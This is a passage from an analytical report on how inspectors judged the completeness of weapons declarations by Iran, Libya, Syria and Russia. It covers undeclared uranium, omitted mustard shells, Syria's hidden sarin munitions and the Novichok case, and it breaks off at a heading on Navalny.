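| "Marivan" | Part of the same programme, with explosives tests | A former mine, used to dispose of old munitions | Uranium particles |
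| Turquzabad | Store for nuclear material or contaminated equipment, 2009–2018 | Ordinary warehouses and scrap | Uranium particles |

The IAEA concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and "Marivan" had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025) notes that the agency also linked the four places, for the first time, to uranium missing from the Tehran laboratory where Iran had kept the material it secretly imported in 1991. The IAEA found no credible sign that any such programme was still running.

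### Was the evidence fabricated?

Iran said that the assessment relied entirely on forged documents from Israel, an enemy that had killed Iranian scientists. It attributed the uranium at Varamin and Turquzabad to sabotage. It also objected that the IAEA had reopened questions the Board had closed in 2015, and had again discussed two locations that it no longer considered outstanding issues.

Iran had reason to distrust the source, and some of the detail seems to depend on captured papers. The Jerusalem Post describes a list from Varamin that classed five containers as "essential" and eight as "nonessential". Inspectors cannot confirm from a swipe sample what a container once held or why someone labelled it essential. Iran also complained that the IAEA had used a single poor satellite image to trace containers from Varamin to Turquzabad.

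Inspectors collected the particles themselves. Swipe samples can't show who left the particles, so sabotage is possible, but the saboteurs would have had to contaminate two sites in ways that fitted Iran's nuclear history. According to Iran's reply, the IAEA says particles at Turquzabad match uranium from the Tehran laboratory, but Iran says it has never seen the data. More than six years after the first samples, Iran told the IAEA that it was still gathering evidence of sabotage.

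Iran's answer about the missing uranium is weaker. Iran says that nothing can be missing because the laboratory's material had been under IAEA seal since 2003. An intact seal shows that nobody removed material afterwards, but not that Iran's original figures were right. The uranium is therefore unaccounted for, but the shortage alone does not prove that Iran used it at Lavisan-Shian, because the original figures could contain an innocent error.

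Even without the archive, there would be good evidence that Iran failed to declare nuclear material at Varamin and Turquzabad, but the purpose of the work would be harder to establish.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations. Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution* reported that the resolution cited undeclared material at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, along with cleaned-up sites and inaccurate explanations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined the attack.

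### What inspectors can account for now

The largest gap in the IAEA's knowledge today concerns uranium that Iran did declare. Before the attacks, inspectors regularly checked Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, an estimated 440.9 kg containing about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as its measure for one bomb, so the stock could provide enough for about ten if enriched further.

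Inspectors have not seen this uranium since June 2025. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that, according to the IAEA's November 2026 assessment, the agency cannot verify the location or condition of this uranium or of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. Some may be under rubble, and Iran may have moved some. The IAEA says it cannot rule out that declared material has been diverted, which is different from finding that Iran has diverted any.

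Inspectors' access improved for a while after the first war. By February 2026 they had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant under construction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). A second war began on 28 February. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but had no access to other facilities. Satellite images have shown vehicles at the Isfahan tunnels where Iran stored enriched uranium, but the IAEA cannot tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying.

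There is also an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but inspectors have never entered. They were due to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

Iran's safeguards agreement requires it to submit a special report on its nuclear material after events such as these attacks, as Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* explained in November 2025. Iran argues that it cannot return to normal inspections while the United States threatens to attack again. In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance.

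Iran's refusal to report on its uranium breaches its current obligations, whatever has happened to the material. But the refusal is weaker evidence of diversion than North Korea's refusal to set aside fuel rods in 1994, because an accurate report would reveal where the uranium is, and a government expecting more air strikes would want to keep that secret even if it had diverted nothing.

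## Was Libya's 2003 disclosure complete?

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would dismantle its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, give up its longer-range missiles and let inspectors verify this. The announcement was also an admission by its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, that Libya had deceived the IAEA, which had inspected its declared nuclear sites since the 1980s without finding the secret ones. Western governments came to treat the disclosure as a model. It seems to have been close to complete on nuclear weapons, but the chemical declaration that followed left out hundreds of filled shells and bombs, which turned up after Gaddafi's fall.

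### Secret talks and a diverted ship

Libyan envoys approached British officials in March 2003, as the United States and Britain were about to invade Iraq, and offered to give up their country's weapons programmes. The talks stayed secret for nine months. In early October, during the talks, the German-owned ship BBC China was carrying thousands of centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. American and British intelligence had tracked the cargo, and the ship's owner agreed to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed the containers. American and British experts first visited Libya's weapons sites later that month and returned in December.

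Officials in the Bush administration gave much of the credit to the interception and the war in Iraq. They thought Libya had been stalling, and that the seized parts showed Gaddafi the Americans knew about a programme he had not yet admitted. Others pointed to a longer history. IDSA's *2011 Libyan Disclosures*, from an Indian research institute, cites former US senator Gary Hart and former American diplomat Martin Indyk, who described Libyan offers in 1992 and 1999. It also stresses that sanctions had cut Libya's oil exports and foreign investment, while its attempts to obtain nuclear and biological weapons were making little progress.

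Libya approached the British about seven months before the ship was diverted, which rules out the simplest version of the American account. Sanctions and the fear of war better explain why Libya wanted a deal, though the interception may explain why it opened its nuclear sites when it did. The cargo gave the Americans evidence about centrifuges but none about artillery shells, so Libya had less reason to think it would be caught if it left the shells out of its declaration.

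### What Libya handed over

The United States flew more than 4,000 centrifuges, many of them incomplete, out of Libya, along with blueprints for a nuclear bomb. Ploughshares Fund's *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet* says Libya bought all of this from the network of A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist behind Pakistan's enrichment programme.

The equipment and papers helped investigators reconstruct how the network operated. The parts on the BBC China led them to a factory in Malaysia and traders in Dubai. The centrifuges followed designs that Khan's suppliers had also sold to Iran, which helped the IAEA discover that Iran had omitted the P-2 from its declaration. According to one source cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Disarming Libya*, the bomb design closely resembled a Chinese warhead from the 1960s. That pointed towards Pakistan, which many Western officials believed had received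 such a design from China. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television.

Libya was still a long way from having a bomb. According to one report, key parts of the design were missing and the warhead would not have fitted Libya's Scud-C missiles. Libya had also separated very small amounts of plutonium between 1984 and 1990. It promised to eliminate missiles able to carry 500 kg for 300 km or more, and the United States removed Libya's North Korean Scud-Cs.

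The chemical weapons programme was the most advanced. American and British experts who visited in 2003 saw mustard agent, precursors (ingredients for chemical agents), stored production equipment and unfilled bombs, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group. In March 2004 Libya gave the OPCW a declaration that filled 14 file cartons. Inspectors finished checking the declared items two weeks later, Fox News' *Inspectors* reported, and Libya destroyed the bombs that month. A 2004 study published by the Acronym Institute noted that "no filled munitions have been declared or found".

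### What patrols found in 2011

After rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, their forces patrolled the country's military sites. In Libya's report to the other members of the convention, *Statement by Mr Ahmed Hassan Walid*, Walid (2011) said that these patrols had discovered "some remains of chemical weapons" in the Sokna region. Suspicious munitions had also turned up around Sabha, in the south. An official of the transitional council had already told local media in October that a warehouse near Sabha held nine tons of mustard shells, according to Army Recognition's *Chemical weapons and ammunition artillery shells containing mustard gas found in Libya* (2011). If the nine tons was the weight of whole shells, most of it was steel rather than mustard agent.

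On 1 November, the new authorities told the OPCW about the finds. Inspectors were in Libya that week to check the old stockpile at the Ruwagha desert depot, and OPCW (2011) reported that none of it was missing. Libya formally declared the Sokna material on 28 November and moved the Sabha munitions to Ruwagha.

OPCW (2012) reports that inspectors returned in January 2012 and verified the declared mustard, which was not in munitions. At Libya's request, they also examined the other finds, mainly artillery shells, and ruled that these were chemical munitions that Libya had to declare. Libya declared them in February, and inspectors verified that declaration in April.

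An OPCW spokesman said in January that the shells were "not loaded with agents", CBS News' *Qaddafi had undeclared chemical weapon stockpile* reported. He was wrong. That September, Libyan specialists took apart two 130-mm shells and sampled the mustard inside, and also sampled a mustard-filled bomb, according to their statement in the OPCW's *Review of the Progress Made Towards Destruction of Chemical Weapons in Libya* (2012).

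| Item | Declared in 2004 | Added in 2011 and 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Mustard agent | 24.7 tonnes, all in bulk storage | About 1.6 tonnes |
| Precursors | 1,390 tonnes | None reported |
| Filled artillery shells | None | 517 |
| Filled aerial bombs | None | 8 |
| Plastic bomb components filled with mustard | None | 45 |
| Unfilled bombs and components | 3,563 | 207 |

The counts of filled items come from the Libya Herald's *Libya destroys all useable chemical weapons* (2014), which listed what Libya finally destroyed.

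### How much was missing?

The OPCW's annual summaries do not give the weight of the new mustard, but their percentages make it possible to work it out. By the end of 2011 Libya had destroyed 13.475 tonnes of mustard, or 53.87 per cent of what it had declared, according to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2011* (2012). The declared total was therefore

13.475 / 0.5387 = 25.0 tonnes

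That is 0.3 tonnes more than in 2004, which fits IDSA's report that the new authorities had found a few hundred kilograms in plastic containers. The OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2012* (2013) puts the share of Libya's chemical weapons destroyed at 51 per cent. Libya destroyed none in 2012, but the share fell because the February declaration had raised the total. Total declared stocks across all countries grew by 1.333 tonnes that year. If the whole increase was Libyan, Libya's total rose to about 26.3 tonnes, which is also IDSA's figure.

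Gaddafi's government therefore left out about 1.6 tonnes, equal to 6.5 per cent of the 24.7 tonnes it had declared. By weight alone, this was a small omission. In March 2004 the OPCW had put the declared stock at 50,700 pounds (23 tonnes), so the official figure for the bulk mustard later changed by about as much as Libya had left out.

But Libya would have had to fill shells or bombs with the bulk mustard before using it on a battlefield, and it had destroyed its declared bombs in 2004. This reassured American officials when the uprising began in February 2011. Paula DeSutter, who had overseen Libya's disarmament for the Bush administration, told The Washington Times (2011) that Libya still had mustard but, as far as she knew, no means to deliver it. On 5 March Jacob Sullivan, a State Department official, emailed Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, that Libya no longer had any filled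 munitions "ready for quick use".

Libya had 517 filled shells, nearly as many as the 550 mustard shells that Iraq could not account for. A battery of six guns, each firing five rounds a minute, could have fired them all in about 17 minutes. That could have poisoned part of a town, though it would not have decided the war. The shells were old, but mustard can keep for years, as it had in the Iraqi shells.

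Libya finished destroying its bulk mustard in May 2013, and the filled shells and bombs by 26 January 2014. In February 2016 it asked for help with its remaining precursors because the storage tanks were in poor condition and it feared that terrorists might seize them. Denmark led the operation that shipped the chemicals to Germany, where the OPCW verified on 23 November 2017 that the last of them had been destroyed.

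### Mistake or concealment?

Officials and militias disagreed about whether the omission was deliberate. In Fox News' *CIA helping Libyan militias in hunt for alleged WMDs, source says* (2015), unnamed American officials blamed "incompetence and accounting errors". An unnamed military source said some militias claimed that Gaddafi had hidden mustard as an "insurance policy". The British prime minister, David Cameron, said in November 2011 that the weapons had been "kept hidden from the world", before OPCW inspectors had examined them.

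Poor records seem a plausible explanation at first. A government that had surrendered its centrifuges and a bomb design had little to gain by keeping a few hundred old shells, and it risked losing the deal if anyone found them. In September 2012 the new authorities were still trying to trace the weapons' origin and asking other governments for information, so they had probably not found useful records.

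Libya had declared nearly all its bulk mustard and empty bombs but none of its filled munitions. Careless bookkeeping would more likely have omitted some items from several categories. Libya also had almost seven years to correct the declaration, with OPCW inspectors regularly in the country.

Divided responsibility explains this pattern better. Libya said that it had made its declared mustard at a single plant, Rabta. The shells may have come from abroad and never appeared in the plant's records. Officials who compiled the 2004 declaration from those records could then have missed the shells without lying. American officials suspected that Iran had supplied them, which Iran denied, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Prepares for More Libya Inspections*. In 2013 the US government said only that there were reports of such transfers in the late 1980s. By 2019 it had found that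 Iran broke the convention by failing to declare chemical weapons it had transferred to Libya during Libya's war with Chad, according to Iran Watch's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2019), which reprints the American findings.

If the shells were Iranian, though, Libya also had a motive to omit them. The CWC requires members to report past transfers, so declaring the shells honestly would have exposed Iran as well.

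The evidence therefore makes a little-known separate stock more likely than an accounting error. Someone was storing the shells, so at least a few people in the army probably knew what they were. It is not known whether Gaddafi told them to keep quiet, or whether anyone compiling the declaration ever asked them. The "insurance policy" theory remains possible, but it rests on second-hand claims from militias that had just fought Gaddafi.

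### Cooperative and still false

Libya did cooperate, giving up equipment that it could have hidden and taking foreign experts to dozens of sites. But it could still have left out a site or two, either on purpose or because the officials involved did not know about them. The OPCW's inspectors then checked the items on Libya's list, which could show that the list was correct but not that it was complete.

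The OPCW could have searched for undeclared weapons only if another member had requested a challenge inspection, the convention's procedure for investigating a suspected breach. IDSA notes that none had ever taken place. Governments that trusted Libya's declaration had no reason to request one, so nobody checked whether it was complete. A new government with no reason to protect the old declaration corrected it, as later happened in Syria.

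In 2003 the American and British governments rejected Iraq's denial that it had chemical weapons, which was almost entirely accurate, and accepted a Libyan account that omitted more than 500 filled munitions. In both cases they relied heavily on how Iraq and Libya had behaved, but Libya's surrender of its centrifuges was not evidence of what it had stored in the warehouse near Sabha.

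## How much of its chemical weapons programme did Syria declare?

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs around Damascus. Counts cited in Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* put the death toll between 1,144 and 1,466. Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility and blamed rebels. The United States and its allies threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the CWC on 14 September under American and Russian pressure, as The Times of Israel's *Syria has started destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials, UN envoy says* recounts.

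Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. It also declared 27 production facilities and a total of 26 locations connected with the programme. Other countries took in and destroyed the chemicals that left Syria in 2014. The OPCW's monthly report *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (May 2026) confirms that all these chemicals and all 27 facilities have been destroyed.

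That was a large disarmament operation, carried out during a civil war. But the OPCW had verified only that the items Syria had declared were gone. In the same report, the organisation said it still could not consider the declaration accurate and complete, more than twelve years after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### How the assessment team worked

From 2014 an OPCW team of experts, the Declaration Assessment Team, examined the declaration. They questioned Syrian officials, read whatever documents they could get, took samples at sites and compared the quantities Syria declared with the other evidence.

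The comparison of quantities is a material balance, like the one for Iraq's growth media. In an invented example, a state's records show that it made 100 tonnes of methylphosphonic difluoride (DF), the main ingredient of sarin, but inspectors can account for only 80. Each tonne of DF can yield up to 1.4 tonnes of sarin, so the missing 20 tonnes could yield up to 28. Inspectors then have to ask for production logs, interview the people who ran the plant, and take samples from the place where the state says it disposed of the DF.

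The work moved slowly. The team's 25th round of talks with Syrian officials was the first in more than two and a half years, a UN official told the Security Council in December 2023 (United Nations, *Security Council, in Briefing, Told ‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist*). The experts met the officials daily for a week to review the unresolved issues. They had already taken samples at two sites during a limited visit. Syria sent written explanations of the laboratory results, which the OPCW then had to translate and analyse.

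By 2021 Syria had amended its declaration 17 times. Each amendment made the account more complete but also showed that the previous version had been wrong. The OPCW has raised 26 issues with the declaration and resolved seven. The other 19 involve what it calls large quantities of "potentially undeclared and/or unverified" agents and munitions.

Iraq had shown that weapons inspectors cannot account for may not exist, so the words "and/or unverified" called for caution. The 19 issues did not by themselves show that Assad had kept a hidden arsenal, but someone continued to use sarin in Syria.

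### Comparing the sarin

In March and April 2017, more than three years after Syria joined the convention, aircraft dropped sarin on the towns of Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun. Investigators could compare this sarin with the chemicals Syria had declared.

Syria made sarin by a binary method, in which workers mix two ingredients shortly before use:

DF + isopropanol → sarin + hydrogen fluoride

Making a kilogram of sarin this way also produces about 140 grams of hydrogen fluoride, an acid that corrodes the bomb and breaks down the sarin. Chemists therefore add a compound to absorb the acid. Syria used hexamine, while the American binary weapons programme used a different compound. In *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, Fadel Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, calls hexamine a technical signature that linked Assad's forces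 to the attacks on Ghouta and Ltamenah.

Hexamine alone is weak evidence of sarin. It is a common industrial chemical and a raw material for the explosive RDX, so a trace in a bomb crater may have another source.

A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW used a better test, comparing impurities in samples from Khan Shaykhun with those in DF from Syria's declared stock. In October 2017 it reported that both contained unusual by-products of Syria's method of making DF, including hexafluorophosphate. It concluded that whoever made the sarin had most likely used DF from Syria's original stock.

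Such a match shows where an ingredient came from, but it cannot identify the pilot or the officer who gave the order. Rebels could in principle have stolen some DF before 2014, but the theft should have left a gap in Syria's accounts that its officials could point to, and rebels had no jets. al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) draws the more obvious conclusion from the Ltamenah attacks, that Syria had either failed to declare some of its sarin or resumed production. The impurities fit the first explanation well, and they would also fit the second if Syrian chemists had made new DF by the old method.

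In April 2020 OPCW investigators held Assad's government responsible for two sarin attacks on Ltamenah. That July the organisation's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used there, declare all the chemical weapons it still possessed, and resolve the open issues. Syria did none of these things, and in April 2021 the convention's members suspended its voting rights, a penalty they had never imposed before.

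### The replies from Damascus and Moscow

Assad's government usually rejected such findings outright. When the OPCW found that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib in 2018, the foreign ministry called the charge "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*.

Russia, Assad's main ally, argued in December 2023 that Syria had fully met its obligations to eliminate its chemical weapons. In September 2026, after Assad's fall, Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, accused OPCW staff of dragging out the assessment for more than a decade to find "so-called concealed elements" of the programme. He said Russia had "reasonable doubts" about findings against the former government and wanted verifiable evidence, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era*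 (2026).

The OPCW responds to the complaint about delay by saying that the convention makes the state responsible for declaring its weapons, while the organisation's staff check what it declares. Its director-general reminded the Executive Council of this in November 2025. The OPCW sends samples to designated laboratories outside Syria and gives the Syrian authorities summaries of the results, which they can dispute.

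Russia's complaint resembles Iraq's in 1998, which turned out to have some merit. But no one was attacking Iraqi towns with biological weapons while UNSCOM waited for documents, whereas the 2017 chemical attacks in Syria gave the OPCW a strong reason to think that its questions concerned weapons that still existed.

### Barrels and cylinders

Assad fell in December 2024. Within two months Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, was in Damascus for talks with the new leader, Ahmad al-Sharaa. Al-bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader for chemical weapons talks* (2025) described hopes that the full extent of the programme would finally emerge. Inspection teams began work in March 2025. By then the OPCW had information about more than 100 locations, beyond the 26 Syria had declared, that might have been part of the programme.

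By January 2026, OPCW inspectors had visited 15 of the suspected locations and four of the declared ones, and had gathered over 6,000 documents, according to the organisation's report that month. The inspectors found no relevant documents on six trips to suspected sites around Damascus in November 2025. The OPCW had asked to interview 23 people, and the Syrian authorities said 11 were available.

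Unexploded munitions also made the roads dangerous. They killed or injured more than 900 people in Syria in roughly the first six months after Assad's fall, according to figures from the Mines Advisory Group, a British mine-clearance charity, cited in OPCW (2025).

In August 2025 inspectors took samples from decaying buried barrels. Laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. The inspectors returned in January 2026 and took four more samples, which contained a second agent. The OPCW's reports do not name either agent.

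This is better evidence than a gap in the paperwork, because the agents are physically there. The breakdown product shows that some of the agent had decayed, but it doesn't show when the agent was buried. The date could matter legally, because the CWC has an exemption for weapons buried before 1977. The agents may also have been buried for disposal rather than storage. In May the OPCW said only that at least four of the locations it had visited "could be declarable".

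In the other case, evidence went missing even though the government was cooperating. In early 2026 Syria reported that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a location in the Aleppo area that the OPCW already knew about. The army opened an investigation, which Syria says is continuing, and Syria has sent the OPCW some preliminary findings.

The OPCW has not reported what the cylinders had contained. Since Assad's forces used chlorine as a weapon, the OPCW has good reason to want the cylinders back, but they could equally have held ordinary industrial gas or been empty. A month before the inspectors' January visit to the Aleppo area, the OPCW had asked Syria to record all movements of equipment at suspected sites.

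### The weapons found in May 2026

The inspectors had to leave Syria in March 2026 because of threats and fighting in the region. In early May a team went to several high-priority locations in the northern coastal and central areas, none of which Assad's government had declared. The team found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets there, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents.

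Abdulghany puts the number of munitions at more than 70 and says the other finds included sarin precursors, mixing equipment and hexamine. In its first report, the OPCW was more cautious and said laboratories were still analysing the chemicals.

The rockets were the same type as those used against Ghouta in 2013, according to UN News' *Syria*. The bombs were the same type as those dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, according to Army Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026). These matches make it harder to claim that rebels carried out the attacks. They also connect the declaration with the attacks in a way the impurities could not, because the inspectors now had undeclared weapons rather than only traces of what such weapons had released.

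Britain's delegate to the Security Council called the finds "further proof" that Assad had tried to deceive the world. Russia's delegate objected to how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame and said the organisation had "long ago compromised itself".

Abdulghany goes further than Britain and writes that the OPCW had confirmed that the 2013 declaration was a deliberate fraud. The OPCW's May report doesn't call it a fraud, but deliberate concealment is by far the most likely explanation. In Libya, officials could have missed a separate stock of shells because nobody asked the right people about it. In Syria, the OPCW had been asking about missing agents and munitions since 2014, and the weapons were at several sites, along with the equipment to prepare them. A few people must have known about them, even if the diplomats who dealt with the inspectors did not.

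In June Syria's new government amended the declaration, as Libya's had done after Gaddafi.

| Subject | Declared under Assad | What has emerged since |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 26 | More than 100 suspected, with two storage sites added in June 2026 |
| Production facilities | 27 | One more added in June |
| Chemicals | About 1,300 tonnes | A nerve agent ingredient added in June, and two agents in buried barrels |
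| Bombs and rockets found in May 2026 | None of them | Dozens, including 42 bombs that Syria has destroyed |

Nobody can yet calculate the share of the programme that Assad left out, as one roughly can for Libya's mustard, because the OPCW does not know the total. Counting sites does not help much either. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and thought that at least four might belong in the declaration. If a fifth of the 100 suspected sites did, Syria would have to add about 20 to its original 26. But the inspectors chose sites according to safety and urgency, so those they had visited may not be representative.

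### What inspectors needed from a new government

Before Assad was overthrown, the OPCW had already established that Syria's declaration was unreliable. It relied on its own samples, contradictions in Syria's accounts, and sarin from attacks that should have been impossible if Syria had given up everything.

It could not tell from that conclusion which buildings to search. Britain argued in 2023 that the assessment team was entitled to inspect every site in Syria without hindrance, but the team had managed only limited sampling at two. A foreign intelligence service could perhaps have supplied addresses, but Assad's officials controlled the roads and could have emptied a building before the inspectors arrived, as Iraq did when it removed its magnets in 1991.

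The new authorities sent their own teams to scout four suspected sites ahead of OPCW inspectors and shared the teams' reports with them. They also let the OPCW scan captured papers, including the contents of 34 sealed boxes in January 2026, and interview scientists who had worked on the programme. Officials who risked incriminating themselves would have been unlikely to give inspectors this help.

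But Assad's overthrow also made some evidence harder to recover. Al-Sharaa's foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, says the old government hid or destroyed records. Some sites are damaged or mined. Syria's UN ambassador, Ibrahim Olabi, has complained that Israeli attacks forced the cancellation of planned inspections and at times halted the work.

OPCW inspectors themselves found the May weapons, and any laboratory that receives a sample can test the barrels and their contents again. The case would be much weaker if it rested on papers selected by the new government, which wants normal relations with the West and has every reason to blame its predecessor.

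### Restored rights and the first bombs destroyed

On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights. The Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) describes this as a reward for "constructive engagement". The decision did not mean that Syria's declaration was complete.

Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only after it met all the demands of July 2020. In late May 2026 the OPCW reported that Syria had not met any of them. But in November 2025 the members had decided that the Council could restore the rights earlier, taking account of progress. This change was sensible, because the original condition would have punished a cooperative government until it solved problems its predecessor had created. However, it also makes the restored vote useless as evidence about what remains hidden.

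In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the aerial bombs found in May, the first chemical munitions they had verified as destroyed in Syria since 2014. Europa Press' *La ONU anuncia que Siria ha empezado a destruir armas químicas* (2026) reports that inspections also confirmed that the newly declared inventories were accurate. As with the 1,300 tonnes, this means that the items listed matched those in storage.

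The bombs were probably empty, since Syria's June amendment listed "empty munitions" and the destruction plan the Council approved in July was for Category 3 weapons, the convention's class for unfilled munitions and related equipment. Destroying them removed a means of dropping sarin but probably didn't eliminate any sarin.

### The position in November 2026

Arias's successor, Sabrina Dallafior, visited Damascus on 13 October. Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* quotes her as saying that the most urgent task was to assess the sites "of most concern from a proliferation perspective", meaning those where weapons or materials might fall into other hands. Al-Shaibani said at the same press conference that more work was needed to establish the programme's full scope, and that Syria had given the OPCW more than 100,000 documents. Asharq Al-Awsat's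 *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) reports that a month later another Syrian minister spoke of 100,000 pages, which may be a considerably smaller collection.

On 24 November Dallafior told the convention's members that inspectors had found more suspicious equipment early that month. The inspectors believed it was connected with the production or use of chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, a report by Syria's state news agency).

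It remains unclear how much sarin or DF Assad's government kept after 2013 and whether it made more. The OPCW has not said publicly when the barrels were buried or where the 75 cylinders went. Most of the suspected locations had not been visited by the time of the May finds.

Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* reported that Syria has asked for a joint roadmap and a timetable for completing inspections and destruction, so that the exceptional measures against it can end. Dallafior also wants to return the case to normal and says her staff are drawing up plans with the government. They can set dates for visiting the hundred or so locations they already suspect, but it is much harder to set a date for finding a store that appears in no surviving papers and that no available witness knew about.

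## What did Moscow leave out of its chemical and biological declarations?

Russia joined the CWC in December 1997 and submitted its declaration the following March. Arms Control Today's *Russia Destroys Last Chemical Weapons* (2017) puts the declared stockpile, the largest in the world, at 39,967 tonnes and says it included lewisite, mustard, phosgene, sarin, soman and VX. That figure covers only the chemicals, not the shells and bombs that held them, according to SIPRI's *Celebrating a milestone*. Russia also declared production plants, storage depots and one facility for developing chemical weapons.

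The last of Russia's seven destruction plants, at Kizner, finished its work on 27 September 2017. OPCW (2017) announced the destruction of the chemical weapons "possessed by the Russian Federation". The OPCW referred more carefully to Russia's "declared" programme in its account of a later ceremony. Its inspectors had watched Russia destroy all the chemical weapons it had declared.

Inspectors could not have found a small omission by weighing the declared stockpile, because a measurement error of 0.1 per cent in 39,967 tonnes is about 40 tonnes.

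### What Vil Mirzayanov disclosed

The published descriptions of Russia's stockpile omitted a family of nerve agents that a Russian chemist had revealed years before the declaration. The chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, worked at GosNIIOKhT, the Moscow institute that developed Soviet nerve agents, where he checked that no traces escaped for foreign spies to detect. In a 1991 newspaper article, and in another written with the chemist Lev Fedorov in September 1992, he said that the institute had developed a new, more toxic class of agents while Moscow was negotiating a ban. These agents became known as Novichoks, from the Russian word for "newcomer".

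The security services arrested Mirzayanov that October, and prosecutors charged him with revealing state secrets but dropped the case in 1994. The prosecution supported his story, because the state would hardly have treated an invented weapon as a secret. His story gained further support after a nerve agent killed the Moscow banker Ivan Kivelidi and his secretary in 1995. A chemist who had worked on the Novichoks admitted to investigators that he had sold some poison.

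Other governments therefore had good reason to think the 1998 declaration was incomplete when Russia submitted it. They said little in public, perhaps partly because they did not want others to learn about the agents. After Mirzayanov published chemical formulas in a 2008 memoir, the United States told its diplomats to avoid discussing the book, according to a leaked cable.

It is harder to say exactly which duty Russia broke in 1998. If Russian chemists made only small batches and destroyed them before 1997, Russia had no stock left to declare. The convention also exempts production facilities with a capacity below one tonne a year. But Russia would still have had to declare laboratories and test sites used "primarily" for developing chemical weapons.

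The United States says Russia has not declared all of its chemical weapons development facilities. In its 2024 report on compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the US State Department names GosNIIOKhT and two military institutes as places where Russia has developed chemical weapons, but does not say which of them Russia declared. It also rejects what it calls Russia's "narrow interpretation", that members need declare only facilities used primarily for developing such weapons. The convention's text supports Russia on this point, since it includes the word "primarily". That wording would be a poor defence for not declaring an institute whose main work was inventing nerve agents, though it might justify omitting a military proving ground with several uses.

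### Salisbury

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the English city of Salisbury. A police officer, Nick Bailey, also fell ill. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, and Britain asked the OPCW to check their finding.

OPCW experts took blood from all three victims and collected samples at contaminated places in the city. They also obtained portions of British officials' samples so that laboratories could compare the two sets. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, though the public version does not name it. According to the UK government's *OPCW Executive Council meeting*, four laboratories detected the chemical.

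The Salisbury samples contained almost no impurities, which Britain took as a sign that a highly sophisticated laboratory had made the agent. The purity made an amateur maker less likely but did not identify the country responsible. In Syria, investigators had matched impurities in the sarin from an attack with those in the government's declared ingredients. The Salisbury samples had few impurities to match, and Russia had declared no Novichok for comparison.

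On 30 June two more people, Charles Rowley and Dawn Sturgess, were poisoned in nearby Amesbury, and Sturgess died. Police found a small bottle at Rowley's home, and the OPCW reported that it contained the Salisbury agent at 97 to 98 per cent purity. This sample did have measurable impurities, but moisture and weather had affected the Salisbury samples, so the laboratories could not tell whether the agent in both cases came from the same batch.

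Britain's case against Russia rested on other evidence. Police used camera footage to trace two men, whom the government identified as Russian military intelligence officers. A public inquiry led by a retired Supreme Court judge also held Russia responsible in December 2025. In April 2018 Britain had told its NATO allies that Russia had produced and stockpiled small quantities of Novichoks within the previous decade. That claim came from intelligence that Britain did not publish.

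### Navalny in 2020 and 2024

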